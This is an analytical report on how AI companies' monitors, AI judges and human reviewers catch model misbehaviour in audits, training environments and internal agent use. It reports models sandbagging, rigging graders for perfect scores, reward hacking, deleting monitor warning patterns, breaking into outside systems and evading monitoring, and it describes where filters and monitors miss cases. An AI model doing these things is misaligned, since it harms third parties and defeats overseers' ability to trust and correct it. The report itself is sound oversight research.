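The human experts had the best label for only one of the 27 features. The researchers' summary overstates the gap by comparing the humans' 58% for detection with the other two sources' averages.

These scores measure how well a language model can apply a label as a rule, which favours short and simple labels. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another, a human worked out that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features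 they looked at anticipate the next word in this way, and that automated methods mislabel all of them.

The researchers conclude that the human labels were better and scored lower because of it. That is plausible, but the humans had written their labels to meet the researchers' own criteria, so the judgement is hardly independent. A label too complicated for a language model to apply might also be difficult for a human auditor to use. The experiment does show that a high score is no substitute for checking a label. The agent had a tool for testing what a feature does to the model's output, but seldom used it because the results did not raise its score.

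### Testing a label

A transcript is direct evidence of what a model did. Reviewers may dispute what the action means, as they did when a model deleted the warning patterns from a monitor, but the transcript shows that the deletion happened. A label on a feature inside the model, such as "deceives the user", is a hypothesis about what a pattern of numbers represents. Even if the label is correct, the feature may be active because the model is reading about deception, and it may not influence what the model does.

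An auditor who wants to rely on a feature's label needs to check that it fits weak activity as well as strong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the most active passages often look tidy, but that the lower ranges, which make up over 98% of a feature's activity, are much noisier. The auditor also needs counterexamples, meaning passages that should not activate the feature if the label is right. The auditor can then test causation by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend also running the same method on a meaningless baseline, such as a model with shuffled weights, to make sure it doesn't produce equally convincing results there.

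Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a simple causal test on a rhyme. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", it ends the second with "rabbit". A description of its activation at the line break suggested that it had already planned the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But it worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. If it had failed completely, the researchers could not have known whether the description was wrong or the intervention was too weak or at the wrong layer.

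Experts can disagree even after such tests. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods made the results impossible to compare. An audit team working towards a release date cannot wait for later research to resolve such a disagreement.

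Nobody has published a typical time for checking a feature. If it took two hours, the 200 hours that cover 1,200 transcripts in the hypothetical audit would cover 100 features. Checking features could still be worthwhile, because one internal cause may account for many transcripts. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker well before it changed language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because anyone could confirm the fault by reading the examples.

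Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often fail to benefit from suggestions of this sort. They first checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify a test model's hidden behaviour, and then whether an investigator with the tool identified it. Tools that passed the first check often failed the second. Investigators sometimes used a good tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, followed false leads, or mistook the hidden behaviour for an incidental quirk. On average, investigators without special tools succeeded about 37% of the time. The most successful tools raised this to over 50%. They generated varied prompts and returned the model's answers in plain text, without examining its internals. The feature tools had flagged more real cases than their reviewers could recognise, so longer lists of features would have done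 little to improve effective recall.

### The 2026 change in priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

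One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that there are more real incidents to explain, including models attacking outside computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

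Investigating an incident avoids much of the difficulty of searching a whole dictionary, because the investigators already have a transcript and a behaviour to explain and can rank features or descriptions by their connection to it. A monitor has to pick out the suspicious activity itself. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Somebody will have to check the flags these monitors produce against what the model did.

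## What reaches human readers in behavioural audits and monitoring

AI companies now produce far more transcripts than their staff can read. Many come from *behavioural audits*, in which testers put a model into invented situations, usually before its release, and watch how it acts. Others come from coding agents (models that write and run software with little supervision) used by the companies' own employees. In both cases AI judges review the transcripts first, and people see a small selection.

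### An audit with Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program for behavioural audits, in October 2025 and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, now maintains Petri.

An audit begins with a *seed instruction*, a researcher's plain-language description of a situation to test. It might, for example, describe a model doing a company's accounts and coming across signs of fraud. Researchers can write their own instructions or use the more than 170 that come with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of Petri. An *auditor* model reads the instruction, makes a plan and starts a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents tools for the target and makes up their results, which may include the contents of the company's ledgers. If a conversation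 produces nothing useful, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

A *judge* model then reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with harmful requests. Petri works through all the seed instructions in parallel. According to Anthropic, researchers then filter the transcripts by score and read the most concerning ones.

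The judge therefore screens transcripts for human readers, and its scores determine which ones they should read first. The seed instructions determine the audit's coverage, because the judge can only score behaviours that the scenarios provoke.

Anthropic runs a larger audit of the same kind on its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes about 1,300 scenarios. Two auditor models pursued each scenario, for a total of about 2,600 sessions, some with dozens of conversations. The wider alignment assessment generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts from various sources. The whole investigation took over a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours spent only on reading 1,000 transcripts would allow six minutes for each.

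Most of the published results are averages over all 2,600 sessions, which can hide a single terrible one. One session with the worst possible score of 10 raises the average by less than 0.004 points, too little to notice on a chart. A person has to look at the top of the ranked list to find it.

Human review was brief in a public comparison of models from several companies. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Petri with 346 seed instructions and averaged the scores of three judge models from different companies. They then made what Anthropic calls a "light qualitative inspection", concentrating on attempts to compromise AI safety measures. They found one clear and seriously concerning case in Opus 4.8, in which the model followed another AI system's instructions. Other kinds of misbehaviour in the same transcripts presumably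 got less human attention.

### One possible case in a thousand transcripts

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026, Anthropic checked the model for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. The check covered 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: all 403 from non-biological tests of the final model, and a random sample of 597 from biological tests of a version trained not to refuse requests.

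Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each transcript two scores from 0 to 10, one for signs of sandbagging and a general one for anything else unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above 1 or the general score was above 3. These thresholds are low, but only 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts crossed them, all from tasks in AI research. The researcher sorted these 20 as follows.

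| What the researcher found | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Found a way to cheat but decided against it | 4 |
| Found a way to cheat and used it | 2 |
| Kept to the original instructions when automated messages urged it to go further | 4 |
| Submitted a full answer, then refused the task | 5 |
| Refused at once | 1 |
| Altered the scoring system to return perfect scores | 2 |
| Flagged because the grader saw only part of a long transcript | 2 |
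| Possible sandbagging | 1 |

The categories add up to 21, one more than the stated total. One real case in 20 flags is a precision of 5%, but precision would be higher for an auditor looking for misbehaviour in general, because the model also cheated or altered the scoring in four other transcripts. The four transcripts in which it decided not to cheat resemble the benign triggers that security analysts deal with. The grader correctly noticed that the model had submitted a worse answer than it could have, which was acceptable only because the model did so to avoid cheating.

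The possible case of sandbagging was hard to judge. The model had to make predictions from a dataset, but it found the correct answers and used them to make its predictions unfairly accurate. It then chose to submit a less accurate set of predictions because near-perfect results might look suspicious. Anthropic did not consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable. The company still found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

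At ten minutes each, 20 reviews take less than three and a half hours, so reading time can hardly have limited this check. Any sandbagging it missed was in the 980 transcripts that the grader scored low. Anthropic has checked some of its other AI judges for such misses. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from the behavioural audit. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by keyword or by other methods that did not depend on the judges' scores, and they found few important misses.

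### Reading before the search

People come in at the end of Petri and the sandbagging check, but AISI recommends that they also read some transcripts at the start. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a seven-step process for use with the institute's free software, which can run *scanners* over thousands of transcripts. Each scanner looks for one kind of thing, such as refusals or signs that a model knows it is being tested.

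Analysts first choose a broad question, such as whether they can trust the results of a test. Next they collect the transcripts in a database and clean them up, which may include removing personal data. Then they read at least a few by hand to learn what they look like. They might pick long ones, or ones in which the agent failed. A language model can help by answering questions about one transcript or looking for patterns across the whole database.

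The fourth step is to narrow the question to signals someone could point to in a transcript, and the fifth is to design a scanner that detects them. In the sixth, the analysts compare a subset of the scanner's results with the right answers. One person can check whether an agent wrote valid code, but it may take several to decide whether an answer was harmful, because people disagree. In the last step, the analysts use the results to fix an immediate problem or as data for further research.

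The early reading helps because a scanner finds only the things its designer thought to look for. The later check measures how well the scanner finds those things, provided the subset includes some transcripts the scanner did not mark.

Neither kind of reading has to grow with the collection. Checking fifty examples takes the same time whether the scanner then processes a thousand transcripts or a million. The number of hits does grow, and when a scanner runs every day on a company's own agents, someone has to decide how many a person will read.

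### Monitoring coding agents at work

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system in which one of its strongest models reads the *trajectories* of its internal coding agents (the full records of what each agent saw, reasoned and did). The company says this covers 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming.

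OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found further incidents. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If there were three, a monitor that misses 60% of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching them all. If there were 30, even one that misses 10% would have only a 4% chance. Employees are also likely to report the cases that are easiest to notice.

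Anthropic uses two monitors, both Claude models, to check its employees' use of Claude after the fact. One reads only what the agent wrote, while the other also reads the requests and other material the agent received. They cover most use of agents, and each flags about 1% of what it reads. A filter then removes common sources of false positives, and software summarises the remaining material in several layers to bring out the most concerning actions. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate those that need more work.

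For the monitor that reads both sides, the filter discards 95% of the flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. The share of remaining flags that get their own summary depends on traffic. If this monitor read 60,000 exchanges a week, it would flag about 600, and the 30 that passed the filter could each have a summary. If it read a million, 500 would pass, and the software would have to merge or drop most of them.

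Anthropic ran one simple test of this filtering, mixing five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people simulated attacks into a day's traffic. Four reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true share of such transcripts that reach them could be anything from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic did not run the same test on the other monitor's filter, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

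The pipeline has caught problems including several of the most dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company and some cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs never reached a researcher, even though the monitor had flagged the exchanges. Anthropic attributes this to the filter's emphasis on a set of high-risk scenarios. Limited reviewer capacity may also have contributed, since a team that could read 500 trajectories a week could use a much looser filter.

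Findings also require work after someone reads them. When researchers find something strange, they report it on the company's internal messaging system, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Staff are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to serious harm, so even a confirmed case may wait for someone to trace its cause.

### Why both companies read about 50 a week

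OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's figure in April. Anthropic's figure was still about 50 in the summer, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second Risk Report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories reaching people each week | about 46 | about 50 |
| How they get there | alert of moderate severity | filter, then selection of the most concerning |
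| What the monitors read | nearly all internal coding traffic | most agent use, with sampling of some traffic |

The similarity may be a coincidence. The two companies have different models, amounts of traffic and ideas of what deserves attention, and many of OpenAI's alerts were tests. If half were tests, its agents produced only about 23 real alerts a week.

The counts also differ in how they change with misbehaviour. OpenAI's alerts depend on a severity threshold, so if its agents misbehaved twice as often, its staff should receive about twice as many alerts. That makes the count a better guide to how the agents behave, although it also rises when staff run more tests. It also depends on where the company chooses to start moderate severity. A company that receives more alerts than it can handle can raise that threshold, and the count will then settle near what its reviewers can manage.

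Anthropic's software picks out the most concerning actions, so researchers could receive about 50 trajectories a week however badly the models behaved. The trajectories would be worse in a bad week, but there would not be more of them. The number barely changed between April and August, although the company's models and one of its monitors did. This is only weak evidence that the count doesn't track behaviour, because "on the order of 50" is a loose description that the company could easily have carried over from one document to the next.

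The time needed to read trajectories also suggests that human reviewers set the limit. Anthropic's agents often work on tasks that last hours or a day. Reading 50 trajectories would take a researcher about eight hours at ten minutes each, or 50 hours, more than a full working week, if it took an hour to follow what the agent had done and why. A small team could plausibly have chosen 50 because that is how many it can read carefully.

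This might be enough, because a person has to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only once, and software can then search for other instances. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that attempts to get around restrictions on network access appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored responses. Nobody had to read every instance to arrive at that rate. Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to do something seriously harmful would probably try more than once, which gives the pipeline several chances to catch it.

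This works well for misbehaviour that is fairly common among the trajectories people read. If one kind makes up 1% of them, and they arrive in no particular order, readers have about a 40% chance of seeing it in a given week and an 87% chance within four weeks. If it makes up one in 10,000, they have a 77% chance of not seeing it in a whole year. Ranking by severity improves these odds, but only for behaviour that the monitor scores as severe. Repeated chances also don't help much if the filter discards every case of the same kind. The filter discarded both incidents with deleted jobs.

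Others doubt that we can learn much about misbehaviour from the alerts. Anthropic argues, partly on the basis of its monitoring, that serious misalignment would have come to light. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) replies that the company failed to notice when its models broke into real systems during tests, and discovered this only in a one-off search of old transcripts. That is a fair objection to drawing comfort from a low number of alerts, but the company missed the break-ins because routine monitoring did not include most test runs, not because reviewers lacked time to read.

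The same is true of another incident that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes. An agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. The accident resembles the two that the filter missed, but this agent was not monitored at all. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents. If researchers still read about 50 trajectories per week under the wider monitoring, it will be much harder to believe that the amount of misbehaviour determines that number.

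### What the companies would have to publish

To show whether reviewers read to a fixed budget, each company would first have to publish weekly counts, excluding deliberate tests, of the trajectories monitored, the flags raised, the flags left after filtering, the trajectories people read and the cases they confirmed. It would also have to give the dates of any changes to the monitors, filters or severity levels, because a drop in alerts after a threshold change is weak evidence that the agents' behaviour changed. If confirmed cases rose and fell with traffic while the number of trajectories read stayed the same, that would suggest a fixed budget.

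Totals alone could not show how many cases reviewers miss because of their limited reading budget. To find out, the companies would have to read further down the list for a while and report what they found. If Anthropic's researchers confirmed 10 cases among their usual 50 trajectories and 8 more among the next 50, reading time would clearly be limiting what they find. If they read the next 50 every week for four weeks and confirmed none of the 200, real cases would probably make up less than 1.5% of trajectories at that depth, or fewer than one a week, and reading more there would gain them little.

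They would also have to read a random sample of the flags that the filter discards, since a bad filter could make the rest of the list look clean. This might have shown Anthropic that its filter was dropping accidents with computing jobs. OpenAI would need to do the same with trajectories just below moderate severity, where a small change in the definition could change whether its reviewers see many cases.

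## Anthropic's 2026 reviews of training environments and past transcripts

Outsiders don't know whether reading time keeps Anthropic's weekly figure near 50 trajectories. The company has been more direct about its training environments, where by spring 2026 its staff could not keep up with the problems its screens found. It has also described three large searches of old transcripts, in which reading time mattered much less.

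### The backlog of training environments

Reinforcement learning trains models in environments that score their behaviour, and it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment might give the model a program to repair, then run tests on the result. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers.

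Some environments encourage this because they are broken. Claude Mythos 5 trained on some mock-website tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other people's accounts, and sometimes reasoned that this was acceptable because the site was simulated. Anthropic found such reasoning in about one in 4,000 of the model's training attempts.

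Problems that staff catch early can be quick to fix. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

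By then, an automated review covered every environment before and during training. Anthropic tested a key part of the during-training monitoring on realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. It was unreliable on cases where the model completed only the graded part of a task, and on one where the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Nobody had measured the recall of the check done before training, which was known to have missed some bad environments. Still, the automated review seems to have worked fairly well on familiar kinds of cheating.

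The worst trouble came after the screen, where neither reviewer capacity nor repair kept up with the rate at which Anthropic was producing environments.

Staff had also discovered that some scoring software could see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to hide its thinking. The leak came from several misconfigurations, and tracing them uncovered other faults in code that had grown messy over time. According to the company's August Risk Report, which thezvi quotes, the leak affected 5.1% of the training attempts for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

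During the month-long freeze on changes, which began in April, one group of staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and fixed them. Environments and their scoring now had to meet an agreed specification. Anthropic also flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and re-certified before it could be used in another training run.

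A freeze relieves reviewers because new work stops arriving. Suppose a screen flags 50 environments a week and staff can resolve only 40. After 16 weeks, the backlog is 160. If no new flags arrive for four weeks, the same staff can clear it. But when the freeze ends, the backlog starts growing again unless fewer environments arrive with faults or staff can resolve each one faster. Anthropic's specification addresses the faults and its new review process may help staff work faster, so both could matter more in the long run than the month of catching up.

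Manual review was still a bottleneck later in the year. After the break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a classifier to catch models probing the limits of their environment. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them. Flawed environments had stayed in use in spring while the backlog grew, but the riskiest ones now stayed out of use until someone had checked them. The shortage of reviewers therefore delayed training instead of making it less safe.

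### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

More staff would not have solved the whole problem, because reviewers sometimes looked at a flawed environment and cleared it. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why.

The rarity of real cases is an unlikely explanation. If 10% of environments are flawed, and a screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, two out of three flags are correct. An analyst at the Illinois computing centre, where successful attacks caused 0.01% of alerts, had much more reason to assume that the next alert was harmless.

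Reviewers may have found it difficult to judge whether a shortcut counted as cheating, because that depends on what the task's designer wanted, much as a security alert can depend on what an organisation allows. The designer knows the answer, but may also want the environment to stay in use. Anthropic plans to work more closely with the people responsible for environments to make its screens more precise, which suggests that false alarms were also a problem. These may have made reviewers less attentive.

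The company is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should help, but it will create more repair work. If reviewers had been dismissing one correct flag in five, catching those would increase the number of environments to fix by a quarter, and a team already behind on repairs would fall further behind.

Wrongly dismissing a flawed environment also does more harm than wrongly dismissing a transcript. A missed transcript is one lost piece of evidence, but a model may practise in a flawed environment many times and learn from each attempt. To see how bad the result could be, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that monitoring or quality review had already shown to be hackable. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) reports that in simulated tests the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.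 In one simplified simulation, the only way to finish the task was to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The model did so in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

That experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments. A single environment that a reviewer wrongly cleared would be a small part of a normal training mix, and nobody has measured how many such environments it would take to do serious damage. The test model showed no signs of trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real break-ins, but it could not find a single root cause for the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue.

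### The July search for break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests of hacking ability two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that there were 141,006 test runs and that staff had identified all three incidents by the following day. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

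Reviewers reading transcripts could not have found the runs in which Claude broke into outside systems this quickly. Those runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and some contained around 2,000 actions. Spending even ten minutes on every run under review would have taken one person nearly 12 working years. An automated search first narrowed the set of runs, so reviewer capacity did not limit what the July review found.

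Gaps in Anthropic's review coverage had left incidents undetected for months; the earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it had applied automated review only to a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for events this rare. A random 5% sample of runs, for instance, would have had a 70% chance of including none of the seven runs now known to have involved a break-in. None of the three affected organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything.

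The search itself then missed the transcripts of the fourth incident, a second failure of coverage, and staff found them only in August. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and had tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping.

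The reviewers' first judgement of the three incidents also needed correcting. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe everything they attacked was simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model involved, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company, but warned against reading much into three incidents.

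By September the company had changed its mind. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its break-in one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the break-in. Staff also replayed the research model's run from the point where it had stopped. It stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the good behaviour that had encouraged them in July was probably luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. One of its AI monitors later made a similar mistake.

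Reviewer capacity limited how thoroughly people could check the evidence about what caused the incidents, but it did not limit the search for them. Finding the first three incidents took a day, while working out what they meant took almost seven weeks. Even then, staff had not studied the fourth incident as closely, and they had examined one of the four similar runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company more deeply than the others. The closer study depended on AI graders to classify large numbers of model outputs. Staff designed the graders and read the outputs that the graders flagged, but could not check everything by hand, so they trusted differences between experimental conditions more than any single percentage.

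### From 481 million transcripts to seven runs

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to nearly everything that might contain another. The search included all the transcripts from Anthropic's own team of hacking testers, many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments, and logs from agents working under other agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

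| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | about 481 million | | |
| Flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 1.9%, or 1 in 52 | 1 in 52 |
| Runs in confirmed incidents | 7 | about 1 in 1.3 million | about 1 in 69 million |

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Its first stage scanned for internet addresses and discarded 98% of the transcripts. A model that attacks a website will usually leave an address in the record, whatever it believes about its situation, so this scan did not have to judge the model's intentions. However, the search would have missed a model that, without accessing the internet, lied to its user or sabotaged its work.

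The remaining 9.2 million transcripts were too many for people to review. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 770 working years. Claude read them instead, which removed reviewer capacity as a limit but made the result depend on how well Claude recognised a break-in. Anthropic has not said how many transcripts Claude passed on to people.

The four known incidents provide a small check on the whole pipeline. A pipeline that missed half of all such incidents at random would have had a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that missed one in five would have had a 41% chance, so a pipeline with substantial gaps could easily have passed. The check was also easier than it looks, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside company and the people designing the search already knew what had happened in them. An incident that unfolded differently might have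 been harder to recognise.

The wider search fixed the coverage failure in July, at least for the records it included. It is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked dozens of similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that there was no fifth one. It also does not rule out milder problems. In August, Anthropic reported that a separate scan of its recent internal tests had found various faults in the isolation of test environments. Models had used some of these faults, though without compromising any outside system.

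### Contractor exchanges about biology

In its third search, Anthropic examined what people had asked its models to do. The company uses classifiers to block requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers.

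These platforms had no coverage for eleven months, so reviewers had no flags to dismiss. The company's February Risk Report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

After Anthropic discovered the gap, it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Staff then sorted the flagged transcripts by origin.

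| Group | Transcripts | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate testing by contractors | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | all 62 |
| Total flagged | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. At ten minutes each, the 92 transcripts would take about 15 hours to read. All 1,197 would take about 200 hours, which is the whole budget of the hypothetical audit but not much for a company of Anthropic's size. Staff read less because they thought they already knew why most of the transcripts existed, so reviewer capacity was probably not the limit.

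That is sensible triage for the company's own teams, if the records of who sent what are reliable. It is riskier for the contractors' *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. The Risk Report says that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the company's vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Many vendors' background checks could not have stopped attackers, even less capable ones. An attacker would therefore have had the best cover in the group of contractors that staff sampled most lightly.

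The random sample only partly addresses this worry. Even if none of the 30 transcripts involved misuse, as many as about 35 of all 378 could have. Staff could have read the other 348 in roughly 58 hours, but they still might not have been able to identify misuse, because an attacker with a red-teaming job would ask much the same things as an honest colleague. Checking the account holders might reveal more than reading further transcripts.

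The screen could also have missed misuse, because Sonnet 5 read the human side of each conversation and an innocent-looking question might have drawn a dangerous answer. The Next Web doesn't mention any test on known cases or any reading of unflagged exchanges, either of which would have helped estimate the screen's recall. The review restored coverage and produced few enough flags for reviewers to read properly, but the quality of the screening and the judgements remains largely untested.

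Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi finds their length less reassuring, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on one problem and need only one good answer. Both are more worried that similar gaps may exist elsewhere.

Other failures from the same months support that concern. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. They had been able to use Mythos Preview without the biological safeguards for about two weeks. Filters meant to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive models out of Anthropic's training data had also been misconfigured for several generations of models. Staff discovered this only while investigating a recent model's odd behaviour.

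## Whether AI reviewers remove the limit

Anthropic's widest search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so Claude read them. If AI reviewers are reliably accurate, human reading time may no longer limit what an audit finds.

AI reviewers are cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive language models make about 5,000 judgements each on essays, chatbot replies and other short texts. This cost about $2 to $20 per model, and the slowest took an hour and three-quarters. Agent transcripts are much longer and would cost more, but an audit team can run many copies of a model at once, and they don't tire. Some models are also very consistent, though a consistent judge repeats its mistakes too. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, had AI judges score the same transcripts five times,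 and the Claude models almost never changed their scores, although GPT-5 often did.

In the hypothetical audit, people could read only 1,200 of the loose screen's 10,094 flags, and they confirmed about 9 of the 100 real cases. Suppose an AI reviewer reads every flag first and forwards 90% of the real ones and 5% of the harmless ones. People then receive about 585 flags, review them in 98 of their 200 hours and confirm about 68 cases, compared with 56 under the strict screen.

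But people still have to check whether the AI reviewer is that good. It has dismissed about 9,500 flags, including nine or ten real cases. If people spent the remaining 102 hours on a random sample of the dismissed flags, they could read about 610, and more often than not the sample would contain no real cases. They would probably notice if the AI reviewer missed half of the real cases, but they could easily mistake a reviewer with 90% recall for a perfect one. Checking the AI reviewer therefore uses some of the human time it saves.

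### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

An audit team could have a second AI model check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same transcripts. Suppose each model catches 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases that both models flag | 81 | 90 |
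| Real cases that at least one model flags | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless transcripts that both models flag | about 100 | 9,999 |

If the second model reads only what the first flagged, and their errors are independent, it keeps 90% of the 90 cases, or 81. If it would make the same errors as the first, including missing the same ten cases, it keeps all 90. But then the second stage removes no false flags and recovers no missed cases. Comparing the models' verdicts wouldn't reveal the missed cases either, because the two would agree perfectly even if both read everything.

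Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

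That study looked at what two models answer when both are wrong. An audit also depends on how often they are wrong about the same item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* as a correlation between errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If that figure applied to the two models in the table, the second would miss about six of the ten real cases that the first missed.

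A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

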